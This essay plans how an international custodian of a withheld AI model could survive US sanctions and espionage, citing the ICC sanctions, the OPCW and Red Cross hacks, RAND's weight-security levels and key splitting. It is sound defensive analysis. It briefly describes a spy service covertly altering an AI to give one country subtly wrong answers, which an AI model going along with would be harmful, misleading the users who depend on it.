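The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It has 125 member states and a host agreement with the Netherlands. The United States isn't a member and objects to the court's power to try Americans for crimes committed on a member's territory. EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) describes the American position as a claim that no state should have to answer to an international body it hasn't accepted. The essay replies that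 any state may try foreigners for atrocities, so states should be able to pool that power in a court.

In November 2024, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which authorised sanctions on people who help the court investigate or prosecute Americans or citizens of certain allies without their country's consent. The order also covers anyone who gives a listed person money, goods or services.

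| Date | Listed by the United States |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The prosecutor, Karim Khan |
| June 2025 | Four judges |
| August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors |
| December 2025 | Two appeals judges |
| August 2026 | The court's president and a senior trial lawyer |
| October 2026 | The court itself |

The United States also used the order against groups outside the court. In September 2025 it listed three Palestinian human rights groups that had supported the court's investigation. OFAC's *Publication of International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations Web General License 10* (2025) gave the groups' partners until 4 October to wind down their dealings, on condition that any money owed to the groups went into frozen accounts in the United States. Under a similar license, a laboratory could pay a fee it owed to a listed custodian, but the custodian could not spend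 the money.

The sanctions affected much more than the individuals' travel to America. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts and Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Some European banks also turned him away. The entry ban extends to officials' families, according to JURIST's *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges who rejected Israeli challenge* (2025).

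The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that lawyers had warned the International Criminal Court's American employees that they could be arrested if they went home, and that six senior officials had left over fears about sanctions. A custodian with only a few people who understand its model could lose them in the same way, even if the United States sanctioned none of them personally.

### The prosecutor's email and the court's new software

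The Associated Press also reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. It is unclear from this statement whether Microsoft cut Khan off or the court did so to protect its contract. Microsoft later said it had changed its policies, and it kept running the accounts of the four judges sanctioned in June 2025.

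Either version is bad for a custodian. The supplier could cut off the director's email overnight, or the institution might do so itself, enforcing a foreign government's sanctions against its own director to keep everyone else's email working.

In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The package's code is public, so the court could hire another firm to maintain it. The Guardian had reported that the prosecutor's office also relied on Microsoft's cloud to store its evidence. Moving a large archive of evidence without losing or corrupting any of it is much harder than replacing office software.

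### The listing of the whole court

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." The sanctions froze any court property in American hands, but OFAC issued four licences the same day that delayed most of the effects. According to Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), one licence allows until 7 April 2027 transactions needed to maintain or wind down the court's operations, including members' contributions, salaries, insurance and utilities. Another allows cloud services and software support, and the other two cover pensions and detainees.

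The court therefore got 180 days, while the Palestinian groups' partners got about a month. A custodian shouldn't count on getting 180 days, because OFAC chooses how much time to give and can withdraw a licence early.

Van den Berg (2026) reported in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* that, after 7 April, the sanctions will punish companies and individuals who serve the court. DAWN (2026), an American campaign group that is suing over the sanctions, says that Americans face up to 20 years in prison and that European banks are moving closer to abandoning the court. DAWN has an interest in emphasising the danger, and the court is still operating under its licences, so nobody yet knows how many banks will leave.

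The sanctions have already disrupted the court's diplomacy. Its members were due to hold their annual meeting at the UN in New York, but moved it to The Hague. The ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) attributes the move to the sanctions on court officials and visa restrictions on some delegates.

On 7 December, members of the International Criminal Court unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to 11 states, including the Netherlands, to negotiate with the United States. They did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate leaders, according to Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). Kyra Wigard, a law professor at Utrecht, told Reuters that the resolution doesn't allow the group to trade away an investigation. A custodian's members should adopt a similar rule before any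 crisis, so that their negotiators can't offer access to the AI in return for sanctions relief.

### Why the EU has not used its blocking statute

The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids people and companies in the EU from complying with the foreign sanctions listed in its annex, and lets them claim compensation for losses those sanctions cause. The Commission could add Trump's order to the annex.

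It had not done so by early November 2026, a month after the listing. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026), and the Commission said it had no date for activating it. Reboul (2026) argued in *The Clock Is Ticking* that the Commission should act before the licence expires. When the Commission last expanded the annex, in June 2018, the change took two months to come into force. At that speed, it would have to act by early February for the change to be in force by 7 April.

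Kallas's caution is understandable, because the statute exposes companies to conflicting penalties. A bank risks American penalties if it keeps the court as a client and European ones if it doesn't. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025) argued that the statute could protect the court but conceded that governments had applied it rarely and inconsistently. Al-Haq was one of the three Palestinian groups that the United States later sanctioned.

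A German case shows how hard the statute is to enforce. Deutsche Telekom, which earns much of its revenue in the United States, cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's German branch in 2018. In 2021 the EU's top court ruled that a company that drops a sanctioned customer may have to prove it did so for some reason other than the sanctions. But the court also told judges to consider whether keeping the customer would cost the company too much. A cloud provider with most of its sales in America could argue that keeping a sanctioned custodian would.

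The statute doesn't bind companies in Switzerland, which has no comparable law. Canada has had one since 1985. It lets the attorney general forbid Canadians to comply with foreign measures, and the government has used it against the American embargo on Cuba. The threat of using it again would be useful to a custodian in Montreal, if the government were willing to act against the United States, Canada's largest trading partner.

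### What SWIFT and RISC-V gained by moving to Switzerland

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It used to keep a full backup of its messages in Virginia. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on the Virginia data centre and obtained records of transfers, including some between European banks. The New York Times revealed the programme in 2006.

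SWIFT then added a data centre in Switzerland, and by 2010 it was keeping messages between European banks out of the United States. The Treasury had to negotiate an agreement with the EU, under which Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request. The United States still gets data, but through a procedure that others can see. A custodian should likewise keep even a backup of its query logs out of any country it wouldn't trust with the originals.

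The Swiss data centre didn't protect SWIFT from the threat of sanctions. In November 2018 SWIFT cut off some Iranian banks under American pressure, three months after the EU expanded the blocking statute to cover the sanctions on Iran.

RISC-V International maintains an open standard for the basic instructions that a computer chip follows. In 2020 it moved its registration from Delaware to Switzerland because some members worried that American politics might disrupt their work. Many of its contributors were still American after the move, and in 2023 members of Congress from both parties urged the Biden administration to restrict American companies' work on RISC-V with China.

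RISC-V's best protection is probably publishing its standard, since US export rules largely exempt published technology. A custodian can't publish its AI's weights, so relocating as RISC-V did would protect it less.

### What ICANN and IEEE learned about licences

ICANN, a California nonprofit, coordinates the internet's domain names. It needs a licence from OFAC to contract with some companies in sanctioned countries, but under its standard terms it used to have no obligation to apply for one. An Iranian company could therefore meet every technical requirement and still be turned away because ICANN hadn't applied for a licence.

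In 2018 a group of ICANN's stakeholders recommended that it commit to applying for sanctions licences for qualified applicants. The group also asked it to look into general licences, which would cover a class of dealings in advance. The board accepted the recommendations in November 2019. A custodian should make the same commitment in its founding rules, or its lawyers will find it easier to reject a user who needs a licence than to apply for one.

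The engineers' association IEEE, based in New York, made the opposite mistake of restricting more than the law required. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on an export blacklist. IEEE, which publishes scientific journals, told its editors to stop using Huawei employees as reviewers. Chinese scientists protested, and some resigned from IEEE's editorial boards. Within days the Commerce Department clarified the rules, and IEEE lifted the restriction.

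A custodian that cut off a Chinese hospital by mistake could restore its access just as quickly, but other users would remember the mistake. Before excluding anyone under a new rule, the custodian should ask the regulator what the rule means, and suspend only the service in doubt until it gets an answer.

### Obeying the host's own sanctions

A custodian also has to obey its host's sanctions, and some of these apply in every candidate country. In 2016 the UN Security Council told all members to suspend scientific cooperation with people officially sponsored by or representing North Korea, so a custodian in any of these countries could not answer a physics question from a state laboratory in Pyongyang. Medical exchanges are exempt, and states can allow some other projects case by case.

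Other restrictions depend on the host. A custodian in Switzerland would have to follow the EU sanctions that the Swiss government adopts. In Canada, the cabinet can ban dealings with listed foreigners. The Canadian government also publishes a list of about a hundred research institutions, mostly in China, Russia and Iran, and refuses federal grants in sensitive fields to researchers with ties to them. It might well want a custodian it funds to apply the same list to its users.

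Founders should be careful not to turn sanctions rules into a ban on nationalities, which would shut out people like an Iranian cancer researcher working in Toronto. In 2008 the Netherlands, citing UN sanctions, barred Iranians from certain nuclear courses and research sites unless they got an exemption. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that this was unjustified discrimination. A custodian can comply more safely by checking who employs and funds a scientist and what the scientist's question is about.

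The custodian can also ask its host for exceptions to sanctions. In December 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, and founders can cite that precedent when they ask for a permanent exception for answers to medical questions. They may not get one for chemistry, because an answer about a pesticide can also help someone make a nerve agent.

Complying with sanctions can create legal risk in other countries. A 2021 Chinese law lets companies sue anyone who carries out foreign sanctions against them, so a custodian that turned away a Chinese laboratory on its host's orders could be sued in China. It should avoid keeping money or equipment there that a court could seize.

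### Preparations, in order

The custodian should secure its banking first, because salaries are due every month. It should open an account at a second bank, in another country and currency, before anyone threatens sanctions. A bank with little American business has less to lose by keeping a sanctioned client. In September 2025, when the ICC feared sanctions on the whole court, it paid its staff in advance for the rest of the year.

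A second bank account helps only if that bank will keep serving the custodian when the first one stops. State ownership doesn't guarantee this. PostFinance, a state-owned Swiss bank, closed accounts with links to Cuba. A special payment channel is no guarantee either. Britain, France and Germany set up a company in 2019 to handle trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. Founders should ask the host to promise in the host agreement that its central bank will make the custodian's payments if commercial banks refuse.

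Next, the custodian should run its own email, identity checks and backups on open-source programs, and practise for sanctions by disconnecting every American service for a week each year. This will probably reveal overlooked dependencies, such as a door lock that needs an American cloud service. The software that runs AI chips is much harder to replace, and old versions gradually become unsafe if the supplier stops sending security updates.

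Third, the custodian should stock spare chips, as well as disks, network switches and cooling parts, which also fail and are cheaper. It has to build this stock before it is put on a sanctions list, since even a friendly supplier may refuse to deliver afterwards. The stock loses value every year, and its chips stay under American export controls.

The custodian should apply for a standing licence in its first year, although this section lists it fourth, because OFAC may take a long time to answer. The licence should let suppliers maintain safety systems and staff receive their pay after a listing. OFAC may refuse to license something that isn't yet illegal, in which case the custodian should at least have a complete application ready. The drawbacks are that the custodian would have to describe its suppliers and payments to the government it was worried about, and that government could revoke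 the licence at any time.

Finally, the custodian should promise staff that it will pay for their lawyers and keep paying their salaries if banks reject them. It should also ask the host for residence permits that outlast their jobs. American staff need individual legal advice before they approve anything for a listed user. Some may be able to get their own licences, but these are narrow. OFAC's *License No. ICC-EO14203-2025-1405217-1* names a single person, can't be transferred and expires on 31 August 2027.

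Courts can help too. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine, citing free speech, stopped the government from enforcing Trump's order against two American human rights advocates who wanted to keep working with the ICC. The ruling protected only those two. In October 2026 three ICC judges were still suing over their sanctions listings, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. If US prosecutors want to arrest an American, a custodian cannot make it safe for that person to fly home.

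### How large a reserve to keep

Suppose a custodian spends $100 million a year, takes in the same amount, and loses 40% of its income to sanctions. It is short by $40 million a year, or $3.3 million a month. If $f$ is the share of income frozen and $D$ is how many months the sanctions last, the reserve it needs, measured in months of normal spending, is

$$R = f \times D$$

If sanctions last two years, $R = 0.4 \times 24 = 9.6$ months, or $80 million. Two years is hardly pessimistic, since the United States sanctioned the ICC's prosecutor in February 2025 and the dispute has grown since.

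Two other cases are worth planning for. The custodian might cut its spending by 10%, which would reduce the monthly gap to $2.5 million. Or its only bank might close the account, which would leave it with no income for three months while it finds another bank.

| Sanctions last | 40% frozen | 40% frozen, spending cut by 10% | No income for 3 months, then 40% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.8 months ($40 million) | 3.6 months ($30 million) | 6.6 months ($55 million) |
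| 24 months | 9.6 months ($80 million) | 7.2 months ($60 million) | 11.4 months ($95 million) |
| 36 months | 14.4 months ($120 million) | 10.8 months ($90 million) | 16.2 months ($135 million) |

A reserve of about a year's spending would cover all the two-year cases. These sums leave out one-off costs such as new software and lawyers, and they hold only if the custodian can reach the money. If it kept 40% of an $80 million reserve in American banks, it would have only $48 million to use, enough for a little over 14 months instead of 24. It should hold the reserve outside the United States and in several currencies, with enough for the first three months at the second bank.

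If the custodian saved $5 million a year from ordinary income, it would need 20 years to build a $100 million reserve. Founders should therefore ask for the reserve as part of the initial funding, before the AI's arrival and the first unpopular refusal.

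## Preparing for espionage

A custodian may not learn of a theft for months, whereas it learns of sanctions the day a government announces them. Immunity can also slow the police investigation of a theft. The founders' choice of seat also determines which country's security services will guard the institution.

### Why spies gather around hosted institutions

An international institution keeps many countries' secrets in one place. A custodian's query logs might contain the unsolved problems of fifty laboratories and ministries, so a spy who gained access to the logs would not need to break into each organization.

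Such institutions also hire from all over the world, and an applicant's history is hard to check if the records are in a country that won't help or has forged them. Foreign diplomats live nearby, and some are intelligence officers whose status protects them from arrest. In 2023 the Swiss intelligence service estimated that at least a third of the roughly 220 staff at Russia's missions in Bern and Geneva were probably spies.

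Police who suspect someone working on inviolable premises need the director's consent to enter, and the director may hesitate or be the suspect.

### The Russian team outside the chemical weapons watchdog

On 10 April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. Their target was the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW was about to confirm Britain's identification of the nerve agent used on a former Russian spy in Salisbury.

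The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* describes what followed. Dutch military intelligence noticed the men on 11 April during routine work, and information from a partner service helped show what they were planning. On 13 April they parked a hired car next to the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. The Dutch intervened that afternoon and escorted them out of the country the same day. According to the ministry, the Dutch stopped the attack before the Russians got into the OPCW's systems.

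The Russians' car was in a hotel car park, so the Dutch didn't need the OPCW's permission to act. The Russians had also bought train tickets to Switzerland for the following week, and one had researched a Swiss laboratory in Spiez that does chemical weapons analysis for the OPCW. A custodian should expect spies to also target its users and contractors, since some of them will have weaker security.

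### The theft of Red Cross records

On 9 November 2021, intruders remotely broke into ICRC servers holding the personal data of more than 515,000 people, including prisoners, missing people and their families. The records came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022).

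The ICRC published an unusually frank account of the breach a month after finding it. The organization had failed to install a critical software update in time. The data was encrypted, but the intruders could pass as legitimate users and read it anyway. The ICRC found them only after it had installed better detection tools and a security company it had hired noticed something odd. It confirmed the breach on 18 January 2022, 70 days after the intrusion began.

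The ICRC presumed that the intruders had copied the records, though it had no conclusive evidence that anyone had published or traded them. It received no ransom demand and declined to guess who was responsible. Mardini, the organisation's director-general, explained in *ICRC cyber-attack* that the attackers had written code solely for these servers. Staff kept tracing missing people with simple spreadsheets while they rebuilt the system. A custodian could keep some of its services going in a similar way, but rebuilding its systems would not make stolen weights useless.

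### The attacks on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court's monitoring system detected an intrusion in September 2023. Five weeks later the ICC (2023) said that the evidence pointed to espionage, and that the Netherlands had helped it respond and had opened a criminal investigation. In late June 2025 the court detected another "sophisticated and targeted" attack, which it said it had contained (ICC (2025)). AP's *‘Sophisticated’ cyber attack contained, says International Criminal Court* (2025) noted that NATO leaders were meeting near the court that week. The court did not name a culprit or list what the intruders had taken in either announcement.

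A Russian intelligence officer who had spent years building a false identity as a Brazilian student obtained an internship at the International Criminal Court. Dutch intelligence identified him, and the authorities turned him back when he arrived in April 2022. An intern at a custodian might never get near the weights, but could learn which employees have access to them and which of those employees are unhappy.

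A host can do less about spying outside its borders. *Surveillance and interference* (Abraham and Rapoport, 2024) reported that senior Israeli officials had overseen a nine-year surveillance operation against the International Criminal Court and Palestinian rights groups. Israel's government called the allegations false. The operation reportedly intercepted calls between court officials and Palestinians. Dutch police could hardly have prevented this if the interception took place at the Palestinian end. A custodian's users face the same risk, so the custodian should give them encrypted devices for sensitive questions and not rely on their own phones or email.

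### Crypto AG and the limits of Swiss neutrality

Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss town of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred countries, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company and had its machines altered so that they could read customers' messages. The BND sold its share in the 1990s, and the CIA kept control until the company's liquidation in 2018. Most employees knew nothing about the operation. In 1992 Iran jailed one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, for about nine months on suspicion of spying.

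After a nine-month investigation, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee reported in November 2020 that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who was behind Crypto AG. The service used that knowledge to decrypt foreign communications and failed to tell the responsible minister, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019, The Local (2020) reported, but the committee still held the government partly responsible for the company's years of exporting weakened machines.

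The host's intelligence service might discover a foreign spy inside the institution and take a share of what the spy steals instead of warning the institution. A government promise to give warning would do little good if ministers didn't know about the spy, so the host agreement should require the intelligence service itself to warn the institution, and let a parliamentary committee check that it does.

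A foreign intelligence service might also control the custodian from the start. It could then read every question, and even alter the AI to give one country slightly wrong answers. Publishing the names of all donors and board members would help reassure users, but Crypto AG's real owners used others to conceal their ownership. A stronger safeguard is to compute a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors from rival countries could each keep the fingerprint and compare it with that of the running model, without seeing the weights. They would also need test questions with known answers, since a fingerprint can't show that the approved version was honest.

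### Security levels for weights

RAND (2024), an American research institute, interviewed security experts and identified 38 ways to attack a system that holds AI weights, from bribery to military takeover. It then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, logins that need more than a password |
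| SL2 | Most professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

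An AI too dangerous to release would be a top-priority target, so a custodian needs SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could reach it yet and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

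The limit on how fast data can leave is one of the more promising ideas, and its effect is easy to calculate. Copying a file of size $S$ at a rate $r$ takes

$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. An intruder who had 70 days, as the ICRC's attackers did, would need to copy only about 330 kilobytes a second, less than a high-definition video stream. If the hardware limited outgoing data to 10 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take over six years, but the custodian could still send more than a thousand words of answers every second. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits ineffective or too disruptive, but they should be less disruptive for a custodian that sends out short scientific answers than for a company serving millions of customers. The limit would do much less to protect the query logs or a cipher attack that can be described in a few pages.

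A custodian can also tolerate more isolation than a company. RAND considered it infeasible to use standard methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A scientist who has worked on a problem for years can usually wait a day for an answer, so staff could carry questions into an isolated building and check the answers before taking them outside. Emergencies such as a new epidemic would need a faster procedure, agreed in advance.

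### What has changed since 2024

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top security level, SL5. It is designed for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Under the draft, the weights are kept in a separate enclosure within an isolated network, and nobody may enter the most sensitive areas alone. The standard is meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but according to the draft, they can't add the necessary buildings and hardware at short notice. Founders would therefore have to design the building for SL5 before the AI arrives.

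The draft leaves open whether private background checks can be good enough without government help. A custodian can ask an applicant's former colleagues about debts and foreign contacts, but it can't search an intelligence service's files. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends that the United States run a national programme to reach the top security level. An American custodian would probably benefit directly, while one in Geneva might have to ask the US government for the results.

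RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its approach from weights to know-how, listing 44 ways to steal the techniques behind an AI. An engineer can pass on some of these techniques from memory in a short conversation, which a limit on outgoing data can't prevent. A custodian should therefore divide its methods among teams and tell each team only what it needs to know.

The leading AI companies are well short of SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3, which wouldn't stop a capable state. This is an outside estimate, and companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defences, but Anthropic also said its 2025 security standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached its Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. Using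 a model is less serious than copying its weights, but any outside firm with a login could expose a custodian to unauthorised access in the same way.

Nevo expects AI models to help attackers with less funding, so defences that could stop a criminal gang in 2024 may no longer stop one.

### What four countries' services can offer

American intelligence services can offer the custodian the most help, including the broadest knowledge of foreign hacking, but they would also have the most use for what it holds. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and it warns that weights are significantly harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

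Even a well-meaning protector can be hacked. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. In November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed a breach of an unclassified system (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). A custodian should assume that its rivals may one day read any file it gives to a protector.

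Canada's membership in the Five Eyes brings better warnings but makes it harder to keep anything from Washington. A 2024 law lets its domestic intelligence service share more information with organisations outside the federal government. Bodies hosted in Montreal have a mixed security record. In 2019 CBC reported that hackers had broken into ICAO, the UN aviation agency, in 2016. An analyst at the American defence company Lockheed Martin had raised the alarm, and internal documents suggested that ICAO staff had tried to hide their failings.

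Switzerland has a smaller intelligence service and many foreign spies to watch. Its cyber security centre was in close contact with the ICRC after intruders were discovered in the ICRC's systems in 2022, but the ICRC had relied on a private company to find them. Swiss neutrality also doesn't guarantee independence from the United States. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to other governments.

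The Netherlands isn't one of the four candidate seats, but it has the best public record of protecting hosted institutions. Within four years, its services caught both the team outside the OPCW and the false intern, although hackers still got into the court twice. The Dutch minister stressed that the OPCW operation had depended on foreign partners, so a small host may rely partly on a larger country for protection. After winning the right to host a special tribunal on Russia's aggression against Ukraine, the Dutch authorities began estimating the cost of securing it so that they could share the bill, according to Intelligence Online's *Face aux risques d'espionnage russe, La Haye fait monter la facture* (2026). Founders should agree on who will pay for security before they sign a host agreement.

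### Accepting protection without giving access

The OPCW case suggests that the host's services should watch airports, embassies and the street, while the custodian guards everything inside its own walls. The host can pass warnings to the custodian freely. In return, the custodian can share samples of hostile software and the addresses an attack came from, after removing anything that identifies a user or reveals what they asked.

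This works less well for vetting, because the host's service has to know whom it is checking. The custodian could mix the names of key staff with those of many other employees, so that the list doesn't reveal who holds the keys. The service should say only whether it has a concern, and the custodian should make the final decision. Otherwise the host could block everyone except people it had already recruited. For the few people with access to the weights, the custodian could also ask a second country's service. If only one service has a concern about a candidate, the custodian should investigate further rather than automatically exclude them.

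The custodian should run its own monitoring and hire private firms from different countries to test it. These firms can attack a copy of the network that contains dummy weights. No serving intelligence officer should work inside the institution, and the custodian should keep any equipment the host supplies out of the isolated network. One named employee should handle contact with the intelligence services and report every request to the board.

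Because these rules stop the service from seeing inside the custodian, it will miss some attacks that it would otherwise have caught, and it may share less with the custodian. The custodian can partly make up for this by spending more on its own security staff. It could also let the service in for a particular emergency, with two employees present and a time limit.

### Signs of failure and whom to tell

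Some signs of failure are technical, and others come from people:

- The model's fingerprint no longer matches the approved one, or someone has changed the guardrail without a record.
- Staff find a copy of the weights or logs that nobody can account for.
- A false question that the custodian planted in its logs turns up in another country's research or in a diplomat's conversation.
- Several employees report approaches from strangers who know what they work on.
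- The private testers break in and nobody notices. A long period without alarms may only mean that the alarms don't work, as the ICRC's experience suggests.
- The host's service stops sending warnings, never warns about its allies, or keeps asking for floor plans and the names of key-holders.

The security chief should be able to disconnect the system at once without asking the director, because either of them might be the target. The director and the board should hear about the intrusion within hours. The institution should normally tell the host country's cyber security centre next, since it may be able to catch the intruder or warn other victims.

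If the evidence points to the host, the custodian should go first to an outside security firm and a contact in another country, both chosen in advance. It should also have a way to reach them that doesn't use the host's networks.

The member or funding governments should all hear of an espionage attempt at the same time, so that none can exploit the news before the others. Dutch officials briefed the head of the OPCW on 4 October 2018, the day they told the public, according to UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack*. If that was the first detailed warning, it came almost six months after the attempt. A host agreement should require a confidential warning within days, even if the host's security service needs longer to finish its investigation.

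Users need to know quickly if someone may have read their questions. The ICRC announced its breach the day after confirming it, then contacted people by phone and letter, and in some cases sent teams to remote communities. A custodian should tell its users directly before announcing a breach publicly, because a scientist whose questions reveal a government's secrets may be in danger.

If the weights are stolen, a wider warning is needed, because the thief could use the model against people who have never dealt with the custodian. Health agencies and the makers of widely used software would need to know what the model can do so that they could prepare defences. The custodian should write these warnings before any theft and leave out details that would help the thief use the model.

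## Dividing the institution between countries and planning a move

Most defences against spies rely on the host country being on the custodian's side. To survive a hostile host, a custodian needs something outside the host's reach, ideally enough to start again.

Spreading the institution over several countries can also make it weaker. Suppose each host has a 10% chance, over the next ten years, of shutting down whatever is on its territory, and hosts decide independently. If the seat is in one country and the only servers are in another, either host can stop the work, and the risk rises to 19%. If two countries each have everything needed to carry on alone, the work stops only if both hosts shut it down, and the risk falls to 1%. But if each host also has a 10% chance of copying the weights, keeping working copies in two countries raises the risk of a host copying them from 10% to 19%. The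 custodian therefore needs a second copy that its host can't use.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposes an international network of laboratories for a different purpose, which is to research safe AI and defences against "rogue" AIs, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio explained that the plan depends on avoiding a single point of failure and too much concentrated power.

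In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), submitted to a committee that advises the US president on AI, Bengio proposed a network of independent, nonprofit laboratories. Governments would provide most of the money, though he warned about the conditions that can come with it. The laboratories would share classified research only within the network and coordinate closely with national security agencies. He suggested the Five Eyes countries as possible members. One advantage he listed was that the work could better withstand a decline of democracy in one member country.

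The network would keep research going if one government closed its laboratory. It would do less to stop a government from taking the results, because each laboratory would have the others' secrets. Working closely with security agencies also gives those agencies influence, even if it isn't written in any grant letter.

LawZero's planned Berlin office only slightly resembles this network. The headquarters will stay in Montreal, and Germany's half of the public funding is for research at the German site, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. The news site BetaKit reported that LawZero is basing its critical AI infrastructure in Canada. Canada could therefore stop most of the work by closing a data centre. The Berlin staff would keep their know-how but might have no machines to use it on. If Canada withheld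 its share of the funding, German money meant for Berlin might not be available to pay for electricity in Montreal.

### Splitting the key to a backup

A custodian can keep a backup abroad without trusting the country that stores it. It can encrypt the weights and split the key, a long secret number, among five holders in five countries so that any three can rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this way of splitting a key in 1979.

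The method works because three points determine a parabola and two don't. Suppose the key is 7. The custodian picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and writes

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x^2$$

Each holder receives one point on the curve: $f(1)=12$, $f(2)=21$, $f(3)=34$, $f(4)=51$ or $f(5)=72$. Any three holders can work out the curve and find the key, $f(0)=7$. Two holders can't, because many parabolas with different values at zero pass through their two points. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, so that two holders learn nothing about the key from their shares.

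Now suppose each of the five states has a probability of 0.1 of seizing the share on its territory, independently of the others. The probability that three or more shares are seized is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

This is about a twelfth of the risk of keeping the whole key in one country. If any two shares were enough, the probability would be 0.081, hardly better than not splitting the key.

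Missing shares can also lock the owners out. If three states confiscate their shares, the two remaining holders can't open the backup, even if the three states never cooperate. The table assumes that a seized share is lost to the custodian.

| Shares needed | Probability that enough shares are seized to rebuild the key | Probability that the custodian is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
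| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Requiring three shares balances the risk of theft against the risk of losing the AI. A backup that nobody can open does no harm, so founders who think theft would be far worse than loss could require four.

These figures depend on the states acting independently, which allies may not do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a common cause, such as a war or American pressure, makes all five seize their shares together. The risk with three shares becomes

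$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0086 \approx 0.058$$

That is almost seven times as high, and requiring four shares would lower it only to about 0.050. Choosing the countries well helps more. If the holders were in Canada, Germany, Brazil, India and Kenya, pressure within NATO would yield only two shares. Such a mix might be worth choosing even if some of those governments were more likely to seize a share on their own.

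The calculation probably overstates the danger from states that distrust each other, because governments that seized three shares would still have to pool them and obtain the encrypted file. Spies are more worrying, because one agency can steal shares in several countries. The custodian can limit this risk by issuing new shares of the same key every few months and having the holders destroy the old ones. Old and new shares can't be combined, so a thief would need three from the same period.

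ICANN, the internet's domain-name coordinator, has a similar arrangement. Seven people from different countries hold parts of a key to the backups of its main security system, and any five can rebuild it. Other key-holders normally attend ICANN's signing ceremonies in person. When the pandemic kept them from travelling in April 2020, several sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff in California. The signing went ahead, but ICANN briefly held, in one country, keys that were meant to be spread around the world. A custodian should decide in advance whether it would let keys be gathered in one place like this or leave the backup locked.

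### What the host of a running model can still take

Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are stored. Running the model requires having its decrypted weights together, normally in one data centre, and the country hosting that data centre can try to copy them.

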